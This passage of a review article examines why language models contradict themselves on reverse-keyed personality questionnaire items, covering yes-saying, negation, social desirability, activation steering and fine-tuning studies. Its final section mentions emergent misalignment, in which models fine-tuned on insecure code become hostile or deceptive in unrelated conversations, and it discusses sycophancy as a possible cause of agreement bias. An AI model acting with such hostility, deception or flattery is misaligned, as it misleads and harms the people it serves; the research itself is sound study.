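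In English, all five models rejected the claim more often in the plain yes/no version than in the neutral one. GPT-4o's rejections rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394 questions. In the "disagree" version, four of the five models also answered "no" more often than they had rejected the claim in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer "no" regardless of what it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

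However, the comparison for the "disagree" version uses the wrong baseline. A model that considers a clause valid should answer "no" when asked whether it disagrees, so its "no" answers should be compared with how often it accepted the claim in the neutral version. GPT-4o accepted the claim 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers imply.

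Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions directly is closer to comparing a forward-keyed item with a reverse-keyed one. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one version of each question, for a total of 3,394 "yes" answers. If a model gives more than that, the excess is the minimum number of questions on which it answered "yes" to both versions.

| Model (English questions) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total | Total − 3,394 |
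| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 | +889 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 | +682 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 | +952 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 | +1,020 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 | −59 |

In this comparison, four of the models lean toward "yes", and each of them said "yes" to both versions of at least 20% of the questions. GPT-4o shows almost no lean. Rejections rose from the neutral version to the plain yes/no version, but this may be because the neutral version always listed the accepting option first, and a preference for the first option could have inflated acceptances there. Braun's counts show that wording changes the answers a great deal, but they don't establish a general pull toward "no".

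Some models do seem to have such a pull. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored how much each tool would help on a scale from −3 to +3, and estimated the score at which a model switches from "No" to "Yes". They then reversed the question, asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now favored using it.

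Let τ be the model's real threshold for recommending the tool, and b its preference for the word "No". The preference makes the model look more reluctant in the original wording and less reluctant in the reversed one:

threshold in the original wording = τ + b

threshold in the reversed wording = τ − b

Half the sum gives τ and half the difference gives b, much as F and R separate a trait from response bias. Of the 16 models tested this way, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B had a b between +3 and +4, enough to move a threshold from the middle of the scale to its end or beyond. The other twelve were still reluctant to recommend the tool after the correction, so a preference for the word "No" wasn't the main reason. These results show that a preference for an answer word can be strong in one model and weak in another, although the questions weren't about personality.

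Meyer and colleagues found similar variety on personality items. The bias estimates for the 56 models fall on both sides of zero, whereas most would be positive if training had pushed all models toward agreement. Random noise doesn't explain the bias either, because a model's bias is fairly stable in size and direction within one questionnaire, though less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. Meyer and colleagues argue that neither sycophancy nor simple yes-saying fits these results, and they leave the cause open.

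Meyer and colleagues' argument rules out a single bias that affects every model in the same way. Sycophancy could still be the cause in the models that do lean toward agreement, since developers train their models differently, and one company's training could produce a lean toward agreement while another's produces a lean toward disagreement. Comparing the same models before and after chat training would be a good test, but Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had already been through it.

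### Missing the "not"

A model that overlooks negations would give the same answer to "I talk a lot" and "I don't talk a lot", but would handle "I am quiet" correctly. This was a natural explanation to suspect in 2023, when language models were known to be unreliable with negation.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested models on 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires. They first reworded the statements to remove any negations, then reversed each one in two ways, by inserting a word such as "not" (direct negation) and by rephrasing it without a negating word (paraphrastic negation). The models had to say whether they agreed with each statement, and the researchers used only the first token of the answer.

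Negation consistency is the share of statements for which a model's answer flipped when the statement's meaning was reversed. Random answers would score about 0.5. Ten of the 15 models scored close to 0.5 or below it. The five that did better were mostly larger models: FLAN-T5-Large, FLAN-T5-XL, BLOOMZ-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All 15 models are now old, and apart from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none had more than 13 billion parameters.

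The low scores look like trouble with negation, but two details point elsewhere:

- Every model did worse on paraphrastic negation than on direct negation. If the models had simply missed the word "not", they should have done better when the reversed statement didn't contain it. 
- A model that always answers "Yes" never flips, so it scores 0. A score well below 0.5 therefore suggests a constant answer more than confusion. Shu and colleagues noticed this in BLOOMZ-1B1, which gave steady answers when they changed the answer words from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", but rarely flipped when they reversed the statement.

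The paraphrases may also have been less exact opposites of the original items than the direct negations were. If so, it was sometimes reasonable for a model not to flip its answer. Shu and colleagues mention that paraphrasing can shift the meaning slightly.

Meyer and colleagues checked newer models more directly by recalculating the correlation between F and R using only the reverse-keyed items without a negation. If missed negations had produced the positive correlations, removing the negated items should have made the correlations fall sharply. The five correlations, which had ranged from +.61 to +.81, changed by between −.03 and +.08. They also point out that the Barratt scale, a widely used impulsiveness questionnaire in their study, fits their general pattern although only one of its 30 items contains an explicit negation.

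This is strong evidence that negation doesn't explain why some of these models are more biased than others. It is weaker evidence about the overall level of contradiction, because a correlation isn't affected by an error that shifts every model's answers by the same amount. If all 56 models scored half a point too high on every negated item, the correlation between F and R would be the same. Detecting such a shift would require comparing each model's average answers to matched items, such as "not talkative" and "quiet".

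### Opposites on the same topic

"I am talkative" and "I am quiet" are both about how much someone talks. A model might respond to that topic and ignore the direction of each statement. If it tends to agree with statements about talking, it would then agree with both. Fine-tuning could teach a similar habit by linking agreement to a trait's keywords. Unlike a general tendency to agree, this should affect some topics and not others.

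The most relevant evidence comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Embedding models learn to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings are with cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) embedded the 50 IPIP markers with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All 1,225 pairs of items had positive similarities, from .39 to .94. "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot" had a similarity of .63, even though people who agree with one tend to reject the other. Items that measure the same trait with opposite keys averaged .58, compared with .57 for items from different traits.

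Opposite items were therefore about as close as unrelated items. When Yanitski and Westbury grouped the items statistically by similarity, one group consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four traits. It included "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas", which have little in common except their negative phrasing.

But the averages that Yanitski and Westbury report imply a mean similarity of roughly .7 between items with the same trait and the same key. Reversing the key lowered the similarity to .58, so these results don't show that the embedding model treats opposites as the same thing.

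They also contain information about direction that an overall similarity score doesn't show. When Yanitski and Westbury placed each item on a line from "anxious" (0) to "calm" (1), "I am relaxed most of the time" scored .82, while five of the items that describe anxiety or moodiness scored between .28 and .42.

An embedding model also differs from a chat model in that it summarizes a statement as one list of numbers before anyone asks a question about it. A chat model processes the statement together with the instructions and the response scale, and can use the word "quiet" or "don't" when it computes the answer. Yanitski and Westbury also tried a model that processes two statements together and scores whether they contradict each other. It gave "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot" a score of −1.00, the strongest contradiction possible.

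A chat model that sees each item alone can't make that comparison, but it doesn't need to if it answers every item from the same self-description. The embedding results make topic matching a plausible cause, particularly in small models, but they don't show that it happens. A direct test would measure whether a model contradicts itself more on some topics than on others, after accounting for its general tendency to agree.

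### Flattering statements

Social desirability is the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression. In *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) distinguish this bias, which depends on an item's content, from biases that don't, such as yes-saying.

Social desirability usually produces coherent answers. A model biased toward sociable answers agrees with "Feel comfortable around people" and rejects "Have little to say". This raises F, lowers R, and makes the model look extraverted. Meyer and colleagues likewise argue that social desirability would show up as a trait and not as response bias.

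That holds only if the two kinds of item differ in how flattering they are. Adding a term for desirability to the response equation shows why:

x = 3 + k(θ − 3) + b + wd + ε

Here d is how flattering the item is (negative if it is unflattering) and w is how strongly the respondent favors flattering answers. If d_F and d_R are the average values for the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, then desirability changes the two estimates as follows:

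change in trait estimate = w(d_F − d_R)/2

change in bias estimate = w(d_F + d_R)/2

When w = 1, if the forward-keyed items are flattering (d_F = 1) and the reverse-keyed items are equally unflattering (d_R = −1), the trait estimate rises by 1 and the bias estimate doesn't change. If both kinds are instead equally flattering (d_F = d_R = 1), the bias estimate rises by 1 and the trait estimate doesn't change.

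"Feel comfortable around people" sounds friendly and "Don't like to draw attention to myself" sounds modest, so a model that gives the more attractive answer each time may agree with both, even though they have opposite keys on the Extraversion scale. The fictional people that Mercer and colleagues created with GPT-4 similarly endorsed both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" by reading each word as a compliment. A model could also reject two statements with opposite keys because both are unflattering.

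In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 models descriptions of 50 invented people and asked them to answer as each person, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted answers a long way toward the socially desirable profile, which is low in Neuroticism and high in the other four traits. The shifts were much smaller when the models had to compare two statements of nearly equal desirability.

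This shows what models do when told to make a good impression, but not how much they do it by default. Okada and colleagues measured shifts in trait scores, so their results also don't show how often models contradicted themselves by agreeing with two flattering statements.

Meyer and colleagues found that estimates for all five traits clustered near the midpoint. A strong default preference for flattering answers should have raised Agreeableness and lowered Neuroticism, so desirability probably wasn't the main influence on the 56 models they tested. But most of those models were smaller than the ones Okada and colleagues tested, and larger models may behave differently.

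Desirability is easier to test for than most of the other causes. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was, and checked the ratings against human norms. If a model agrees with both statements in a pair because they sound desirable, it should do so mainly when both have high ratings. A model that tends to agree with any statement should also agree with both statements in unflattering pairs.

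### How the question is asked

Researchers often put each item in a fresh chat so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A model that has agreed with "Start conversations" therefore has no record of that answer when it gets "Have little to say". A person filling in a questionnaire can remember the earlier answer and stay consistent with it.

Keeping all the items in one chat could therefore reduce contradictions, or increase them if the model starts repeating the same number. Meyer and colleagues found a link between reverse-keyed items and apparent reliability both when items shared a chat and when each had a fresh one, so fresh chats are not the whole explanation. But that link could remain strong even if contradictions became less common, and Meyer and colleagues tested the proprietary models only in fresh chats.

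The order of the response options matters too. A model that prefers the last option, or the number 5, seems biased toward agreeing when 5 means "very accurate" and toward disagreeing when 5 means "very inaccurate". Chidichimo and colleagues looked at a survey question about attention to politics. Reversing its options reduced the share of people who chose the first category by about 4.4 percentage points, while the effect on models varied in size and direction.

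Reversing the scale for the whole questionnaire doesn't solve the problem, because a preference for the number 5 still affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally. Only the direction of the apparent bias changes. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half of the items, but they haven't tried it. If equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items had reversed scales, a preference for a number would cancel out, but a preference for the words "very accurate" would remain. The method could therefore help show whether models prefer the number or the words.

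One-word answers can exaggerate a contradiction. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.52 for both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". At temperature zero it answers "Yes" to both, although it barely favored "Yes" either time. Reading the probabilities instead avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues did so for the open-weight models and found the same overall pattern as with written answers, so near-ties can't be the main reason those models agree with both items.

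A model that must answer in one word also can't work out in writing what "not quiet" implies. Step-by-step reasoning might help with difficult wording, but it may not remove every contradiction. Mercer and colleagues asked for a reason with every rating, and GPT-4 still endorsed both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable".

Small changes in format can also alter answers. When Shu and colleagues replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark, GPT-4's answer changed or became invalid for 12% of the statements. Newer models seem much steadier. Eight of the nine models that Chidichimo and colleagues tested gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question about values, while people did so about 85% of the time. Some of these models still contradict themselves on opposite statements, so general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to be the reason.

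### The pattern each cause predicts

Asking about one characteristic in all four forms would distinguish many of these causes. The table shows how a model that otherwise answers as an extravert would respond under each cause.

| Cause | "Talkative" | "Not talkative" | "Quiet" | "Not quiet" | What would identify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (consistent answers) | agree | disagree | disagree | agree | All four answers flip when the model answers as an introvert |
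| Yes-saying | agree | agree | agree | agree | The model also agrees with unrelated statements, and agrees when answering as an introvert |
| No-saying | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree | The model also rejects unrelated statements, and says "yes" to "Do you disagree?" |
| Preference for the word "no" | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree | The model says "no" even to "Do you disagree?" |
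| Assuming that all items point the same way | agree | agree | agree | agree | The model rejects all four as an introvert, and improves when each item comes in a fresh chat |
| Missing the "not" | agree | agree | disagree | disagree | Errors occur only on items with a negation |
| Taking "quiet" to mean "talkative" | agree | disagree | agree | disagree | Errors occur only on items with the opposite word |
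| Responding only to the topic | agree | agree | agree | agree | The model doesn't agree with everything on other topics |
| Social desirability | varies | varies | varies | varies | Agreement follows ratings of how flattering each statement is |
| Option order or answer format | varies | varies | varies | varies | Answers change with the order of the options or the form of the reply |

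## What happens to reverse-keyed answers when a trait is prompted, steered or trained in?

If a model takes on a trait coherently, its answers to forward-keyed items rise and its raw answers to reverse-keyed items fall. Naming the trait in the prompt is enough to produce this pattern in several models, including some small ones. There is much less evidence for steering and fine-tuning, because researchers usually publish a single score per trait. None of the studies below reports F and R for the same model before and after training.

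The totals still contain some information. A perfect score rules out double endorsement, and three of one fine-tuned model's scores are exactly what it would get by giving the same answer to every item.

### Personas made of everyday details

Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 while the models played 100 fictional people. A few short statements described each person, for example as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. The models answered the questionnaire twice, once with each item in a fresh chat and once with their earlier answers visible.

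The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across personas. Each item gets a loading, a number for how closely it follows the group and in which direction. In human data, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items of a trait load on the same component with opposite signs. GPT-4's answers showed this pattern only partly, and the other two models' answers in fresh chats didn't show it at all. Letting GPT-4 see its earlier answers made little difference.

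Under the response equation, the two keys separate only if the personas differ more in the trait than in response bias. If they don't separate, the cause could be a lot of bias or very little variation in the trait. The second is a real concern here, because you can't tell much about whether someone keeps their desk tidy from knowing that they love to hike. In the experiment, two of the models didn't turn vague personas into coherent profiles, but a persona that specifies the trait is a fairer test.

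### Telling the model which trait to have

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova directly told six models that they were high or low in one Big Five trait, such as Extraversion, and then gave them the 50 IPIP markers. Each model answered the questionnaire 100 times for each trait and level.

Three of the models answered forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items very consistently when told to be high in a trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored 5.00 on Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, which is possible only if it gave a 5 to the forward-keyed items and a 1 to the reverse-keyed ones in practically every run. Gemma 2 and GPT-4o Mini were nearly as consistent, while Llama 3.2, Mistral NeMo and Claude 3 Haiku made more mistakes.

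For each trait and level, Kao and Volkova name the item that a model got wrong most often. These are all the cases in which they list one for a high-trait prompt:

| Model | Trait set to high | Worst item | Key | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | Extraversion | Don't talk a lot | reverse | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 | Agreeableness | Feel little concern for others | reverse | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 | Conscientiousness | Leave my belongings around | reverse | 52% |
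| Llama 3.2 | Neuroticism | Often feel blue | forward | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | Openness | Am not interested in abstract ideas | reverse | 50% |
| Mistral NeMo | Extraversion | Don't like to draw attention to myself | reverse | 13% |
| Mistral NeMo | Neuroticism | Often feel blue | forward | 19% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Extraversion | Am quiet around strangers | reverse | 26% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Conscientiousness | Often forget to put things back in their proper place | reverse | 18% |
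| Claude 3 Haiku | Neuroticism | Am relaxed most of the time | reverse | 93% |

Eight of the ten are reverse-keyed. If each of a trait's ten items were equally likely to be the worst, the expected number would be 3.6, because most items for these traits are forward-keyed. (The IPIP markers measure Emotional Stability, so scoring them for Neuroticism flips the keys and leaves two reverse-keyed items.) Ten cases from three models is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that the prompt moved forward-keyed answers more reliably than reverse-keyed ones.

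Five of the eight reverse-keyed items don't contain a negation, so overlooking the word "not" can't be the whole explanation. A preference for flattering answers doesn't fit well either, because Llama 3.2 usually failed to reject "Feel little concern for others" even though it was supposed to be highly agreeable.

A miss may be a neutral answer rather than double endorsement, because Kao and Volkova counted a 3 as wrong. Claude 3 Haiku may have agreed that it was relaxed in 93% of its runs, or it may have answered 3 in many of them. They also report only one item per trait, which isn't enough to calculate F and R.

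The low-trait prompts produced more errors but no such pattern. Nine of the 23 worst items were reverse-keyed, close to the expected 8.4. Social desirability looks like the better explanation here. When told to be low in Agreeableness, five of the six models did worst on "Insult people", and Llama 3.2 did worst on "Am not really interested in others". All six struggled to play someone with a poor vocabulary or a slow mind. The wrong answer was the more flattering one in 20 of the 23 cases, and the three exceptions were all "Worry about things".

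The same model can therefore fail on different items for different reasons, depending on whether the prompt specifies a high or low level of the trait. Averaging the two conditions would hide this difference.

### Steering the activations

At each layer, a language model turns its input into lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations while the model runs. If the vector's direction corresponds to extraversion in the model, the output should become more extraverted without any change to the prompt.

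In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) made such vectors for Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer the IPIP markers as 406 fictional characters and used regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait score. They then showed the model ten Extraversion statements, five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed, and asked it to choose the five that suited it best.

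In Frising and Balcells's experiment, a model picks five of ten statements. With the best vector, stronger steering toward extraversion increased the share of forward-keyed choices and decreased the share of reverse-keyed ones. The paper plots the two keys separately, which is unusual, but each line determines the other, since a model that picks k forward-keyed statements has to pick 5 − k reverse-keyed ones. The experiment can show which key a model favors, but it can't detect double endorsement, because a model that would agree with all ten statements still has to leave five out.

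The effect also depended on the prompt. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements however strongly the researchers steered it toward introversion. Frising and Balcells mention that steering also shifts ordinary agreement ratings, and those ratings would be more useful for comparing F and R.

Forced choice causes the same problem in tests of trait adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that each raise or lower one trait. Researchers have trained adapters for all the Big Five traits and checked the model's self-description with TRAIT, a large set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenarios. The model picks one reply per scenario, so there is no F or R to compare.

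In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer the 120-item IPIP-NEO, reworded in the second person, using ordinary ratings. They also asked open-ended questions about what the model would do in a given situation. Their main results come from the open-ended questions, because the questionnaire answers showed few clear patterns. The questionnaire results they report are based on trait totals, not on separate means for the two keys.

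The missing split is important because of how Blas and colleagues recorded activations. They started from 1,000 first-person statements, half expressing a trait and half its opposite, and used two settings. In one, the model made the statement about itself. In the other, it answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the statement described it. They note that activations from the yes/no setting reflect the meanings of "Yes" and "No", which made the two groups very easy to tell apart.

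A vector made from those activations could therefore push a model toward "yes" as well as toward the trait. This would amount to injecting response bias. It would raise F and R together, and on an unbalanced scale it would raise the total too. By Johnson's key, 7 of the 24 Neuroticism items in the 120-item version are reverse-keyed, so p = 7/24 and a bias of one point adds

1 − 2 × 7/24 ≈ 0.42

to the score. A researcher who saw only the total could mistake this for a modest increase in Neuroticism.

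Blas and colleagues' comparison of six types of vector gives some reason to suspect this. They counted how often each type produced the strongest steering effect, with ties counting for every winner:

| Vector (difference between average activations) | Strongest on the questionnaire | Strongest on open-ended questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From self-descriptions | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| From yes/no answers | 28.6% | 1.2% |

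The yes/no vectors were fairly competitive on the questionnaire but almost never the best at changing what the model said it would do. A vector for agreement would produce this pattern. But the questionnaire options were the letters A to E, so a push toward the word "yes" would have had to carry over to the letters that stand for agreement. Other explanations are possible, such as a vector that captures the trait but works poorly in longer text. Publishing F and R for both kinds of vector would help settle the question.

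### Training on dialogues

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so in principle the trait should persist without a prompt or a steering vector. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the larger data sets for training traits in this way, with 100,000 short dialogues.

They began with 846,304 Facebook posts labeled with the authors' Big Five scores, and fine-tuned a separate Llama 3 8B model on the posts for each trait. These models served as experts in how people high or low in the trait write. To generate a dialogue, Li and colleagues took a social situation from an existing collection and had Llama 3 70B write the reply, adding the expert's preferences to its own at every token:

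z_combined = z_base + γ z_expert

Here z is the list of scores that a model gives to every possible next token, and γ, set to 0.5, controls the expert's influence. Each reply has a high and a low version. For example, when a friend asks how someone is feeling after a difficult moment, the extravert suggests celebrating with a drink and the introvert wants to go back to their room and rest.

They trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 on these dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives it two replies to the same message and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. To train high Extraversion, they used the extravert's reply as the preferred one and the introvert's as the rejected one. The dialogues don't contain questionnaire items, so a model that scores well must either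 generalize from conversation to self-description or have already learned what the trait means.

The second possibility is a serious complication, because the prompt named the trait and its level during the test as well as during training. The scores therefore show the combined effect of training and prompting. Here are the BFI-44 results for the 8B model, together with the score it would get from answering 5 to every item (for the high targets) or 1 to every item (for the low targets):

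| Target | Prompt only | SFT | DPO | Same answer to every item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Openness | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Low Openness | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| High Conscientiousness | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Low Conscientiousness | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| High Extraversion | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Low Extraversion | 1.9 | 2.7 | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| High Agreeableness | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
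| Low Agreeableness | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| High Neuroticism | 4.1 | 4.1 | **3.5** | 3.5 |
| Low Neuroticism | 1.6 | **2.5** | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The last column gives the score expected from answering all 5s (5 − 4p) or all 1s (1 + 4p). The three scores in bold exactly match the values in that column. In all three cases, training also left the model further from its target than the prompt alone did.

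The 70B model did not have this problem. After either kind of training, it scored 5.0 on all five traits when told to be high in them. Prompting alone had already produced scores of 5.0 on four traits and 4.9 on Agreeableness, so training could hardly raise them. Training did lower most of its scores when it was told to be low in a trait.

Another comparison by Li and colleagues suggests how much the prompt contributes. When they gave the 70B model ten example dialogues instead of a trait name, it averaged 4.1 for high targets and 2.2 for low ones. After SFT, the model averaged 4.2 and 2.1 with the same kind of prompt. If the prompt used after SFT also left out the trait's name, then naming the trait accounts for most of the gap between 4.2 and 5.0, and training alone adds very little.

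### What a score of 5.0 rules out

A model can average 5.0 only by giving 5 to every forward-keyed item and 1 to every reverse-keyed item. Published scores are rounded, so it's worth checking how much double endorsement a reported 5.0 could include.

If a model answers 4 to a reverse-keyed item, recoding turns the answer into a 2, which is three points below the maximum. Li and colleagues averaged five runs. On the ten-item Openness scale, the longest in the BFI-44, a single such answer in a single run lowers the average by

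3/(10 × 5) = 0.06

That gives 4.94, which rounds to 4.9. The effect is larger on the shorter scales. If Li and colleagues used the standard key, a reported 5.0 therefore means that the model didn't agree with any reverse-keyed item in any of the five runs. The 1.0 for low Agreeableness likewise requires a 1 on the forward-keyed items and a 5 on the reverse-keyed ones.

Fine-tuning on dialogues doesn't have to produce contradictions. The 70B model avoided them for all the high targets, and the 8B model for some of its targets. But both models had just been told what trait to show, so this was an easier test than asking them to describe themselves without a reminder.

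### What scores of 3.5 and 2.5 allow

The 8B model's 3.5 for high Neuroticism is much harder to interpret. The scale has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, so

score = (5F + 3(6 − R))/8

Setting the score to 3.5 gives

5F − 3R = 10

Many combinations satisfy this equation:

| F | R | Kind of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 | 5 | Strongly agrees with everything |
| 4.4 | 4 | Agrees with both kinds of item |
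| 3.8 | 3 | Agrees with forward-keyed items, neutral on reverse-keyed ones |
| 3.2 | 2 | Coherent but only slightly neurotic |
| 2.6 | 1 | Rejects both kinds of item, especially the reverse-keyed ones |

Answering 5 to everything is thus one possibility among several. But if training pushed the forward-keyed answers all the way to 5, as it did for high Openness and Conscientiousness, then R must also be 5. Likewise, a score of 2.5 for low Extraversion requires 5F − 3R = 2, so if F is 1, R must also be 1. The model would then strongly disagree with both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet."

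The lack of spread between runs fits this reading. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0 for all three matching scores, although they sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness. Changing one answer by one point in one of five runs would produce a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the totals must have been almost constant. A model that always gives the same extreme answer would produce this result, but so would a model with any other fixed set of answers. Before training, the 8B model scored 3.0 with no spread on four of the five traits, which is the score it would get by answering 3 to every item.

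A scoring mistake could produce the same numbers. If someone forgot to recode the reverse-keyed items, a perfectly coherent neurotic with F = 5 and R = 1 would score (25 + 3)/8 = 3.5, and an equally coherent introvert would score 2.5. The other results are evidence against this, because without recoding, no coherent model could score 5.0 on any of these scales, and a model that answered consistently with low Agreeableness could not score 1.0.

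A score may also match a special value by coincidence. The low-Conscientiousness score was 1.6 for both kinds of training on the 8B model, for several prompts on the 70B model, and for GPT-4o. No uniform pattern gives 1.6, so the models evidently got the same score for other reasons, perhaps because they all deviated from their usual answers on one or two of the same items.

The longer questionnaire offers a partial check. Li and colleagues also gave the 8B model the 120-item IPIP-NEO. By Johnson's key, 7 of its 24 Neuroticism items and 6 of its 24 Extraversion items are reverse-keyed, so the uniform scores can be calculated in the same way:

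| 8B model | BFI-44 | Uniform answers | IPIP-NEO-120 | Uniform answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, high Neuroticism | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| DPO, low Extraversion | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| SFT, low Neuroticism | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The high-Neuroticism result matches uniform agreement on both questionnaires, even though they mix forward- and reverse-keyed items in different proportions. This makes uniform agreement a more plausible explanation for that score than it would be from the BFI-44 alone. The other two results don't match uniform rejection on the IPIP-NEO, so if the model did reject every item on the BFI-44 in those cases, it didn't do so on both questionnaires.

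When told to be *low* in Neuroticism, the DPO model scored 3.7 on the IPIP-NEO, almost the same as when told to be high. On the BFI-44, the same instruction produced a score of 1.1, which is low, as instructed. If the model answered 5 to nearly every item regardless of the instruction, that would explain the two IPIP-NEO scores but not the BFI-44 score. The two questionnaires may have used different answer formats, in which case a preference for a particular number or letter would show up on one and not the other.

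Uniform agreement is a good explanation for the high-Neuroticism score and a possible one for the other two, but the totals don't prove it. The answers to the eight Neuroticism items would show whether the model agreed with "Is relaxed, handles stress well" after being told that it was highly neurotic.

### Steadier answers without the right profile

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more stable without making them more accurate. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 personal essays by people whose Big Five traits were labeled as high or low. The largest model was GPT-3.5, and the others had 2 to 8 billion parameters.

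Researchers assigned each model each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits. The model wrote an essay in character, then answered the IPIP-NEO with the essay as context. Training reduced the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%, depending on the model and the questionnaire's wording. The researchers regard this as improved reliability, since untrained models are known to change their answers when the wording changes.

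However, lower variance isn't always an improvement. Rajput and colleagues say they calculated variance over the 32 personality types. If they compared answers to the same item across types, a faithful model should have a high variance. Half of the types are extraverted and half are not, so answers to "Start conversations" should be split between the top and bottom of the scale. An even split between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4, while giving the same answer every time has a variance of 0. Training lowered the models' variance from between 1.5 and 1.9 to between 1.2 and 1.5, which on this reading is further from the faithful pattern.

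The test of complete profiles supports the pessimistic reading. A profile counted as matched only if all five traits came out on the correct side. Gemma 7B had the best result before any training, matching 3 of 32 profiles. No trained model matched more than 2, even when its training also included part of the questionnaire, with answers that suited the assigned personality.

Random guessing would match one profile in 32 on average, because (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. A model that ignored the assignment and always gave the same answers would also match one, since its single profile would be correct for one of the 32 types. A result of 1 of 32, which was common among the trained models, is therefore no better than ignoring the assignment.

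Two matches aren't much better. If the five traits were independent and the model got each one right with probability q, then matching 2 of 32 profiles would correspond to

q⁵ = 2/32, so q ≈ 0.57

That is only slightly better than a coin toss on each trait. Rajput and colleagues warn that reporting one trait at a time can make such a model look more successful than it is.

Double endorsement could be part of the problem, because it pulls scores toward a fixed value set by the mix of keys rather than the assigned trait. But a model could also answer coherently and have the wrong personality. The essays are a weak source of information about traits, which Rajput and colleagues consider the main limitation. A count of matched profiles can't distinguish the two failures. F and R could, because an incoherent model would have a large bias estimate and a coherent model with the wrong personality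 would have a small one.

### More extreme answers after training on insecure code

Even training that has nothing to do with personality can change questionnaire answers. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code often become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) examines whether such models also become worse at playing different characters.

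One of their experiments used GPT-4o and the BFI-44. The model played 100 personas and answered every item ten times for each. Costa and Vicente compared the original model with one trained on insecure code and one trained on similar but secure code:

| GPT-4o on the BFI-44 | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of answers that were 1 or 5 | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
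| Change in differences between personas | – | +1% | +88% |
| Change in repeatability within a persona | – | −57% | −77% |

After training on insecure code, the model used the ends of the scale twice as often. The comparison with secure code shows that fine-tuning on code alone doesn't explain the increase. But much of the loss of repeatability occurred with both kinds of code.

Costa and Vicente also checked whether the insecure model had stopped following instructions. They gave it tables that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number next to a given letter, in the same short answer format as their main questionnaire. The model answered all 300 questions correctly.

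None of the three measures in the table distinguishes a coherent personality from a contradictory one. For example, a perfectly consistent extreme extravert and a respondent who strongly agrees with every item both have 100% extreme answers. Reverse-scoring an item replaces x with 6 − x, which swaps the 1s and the 5s but leaves the share of extreme answers unchanged. It also doesn't affect the spread between personas or between repetitions, as Costa and Vicente point out for their two metrics.

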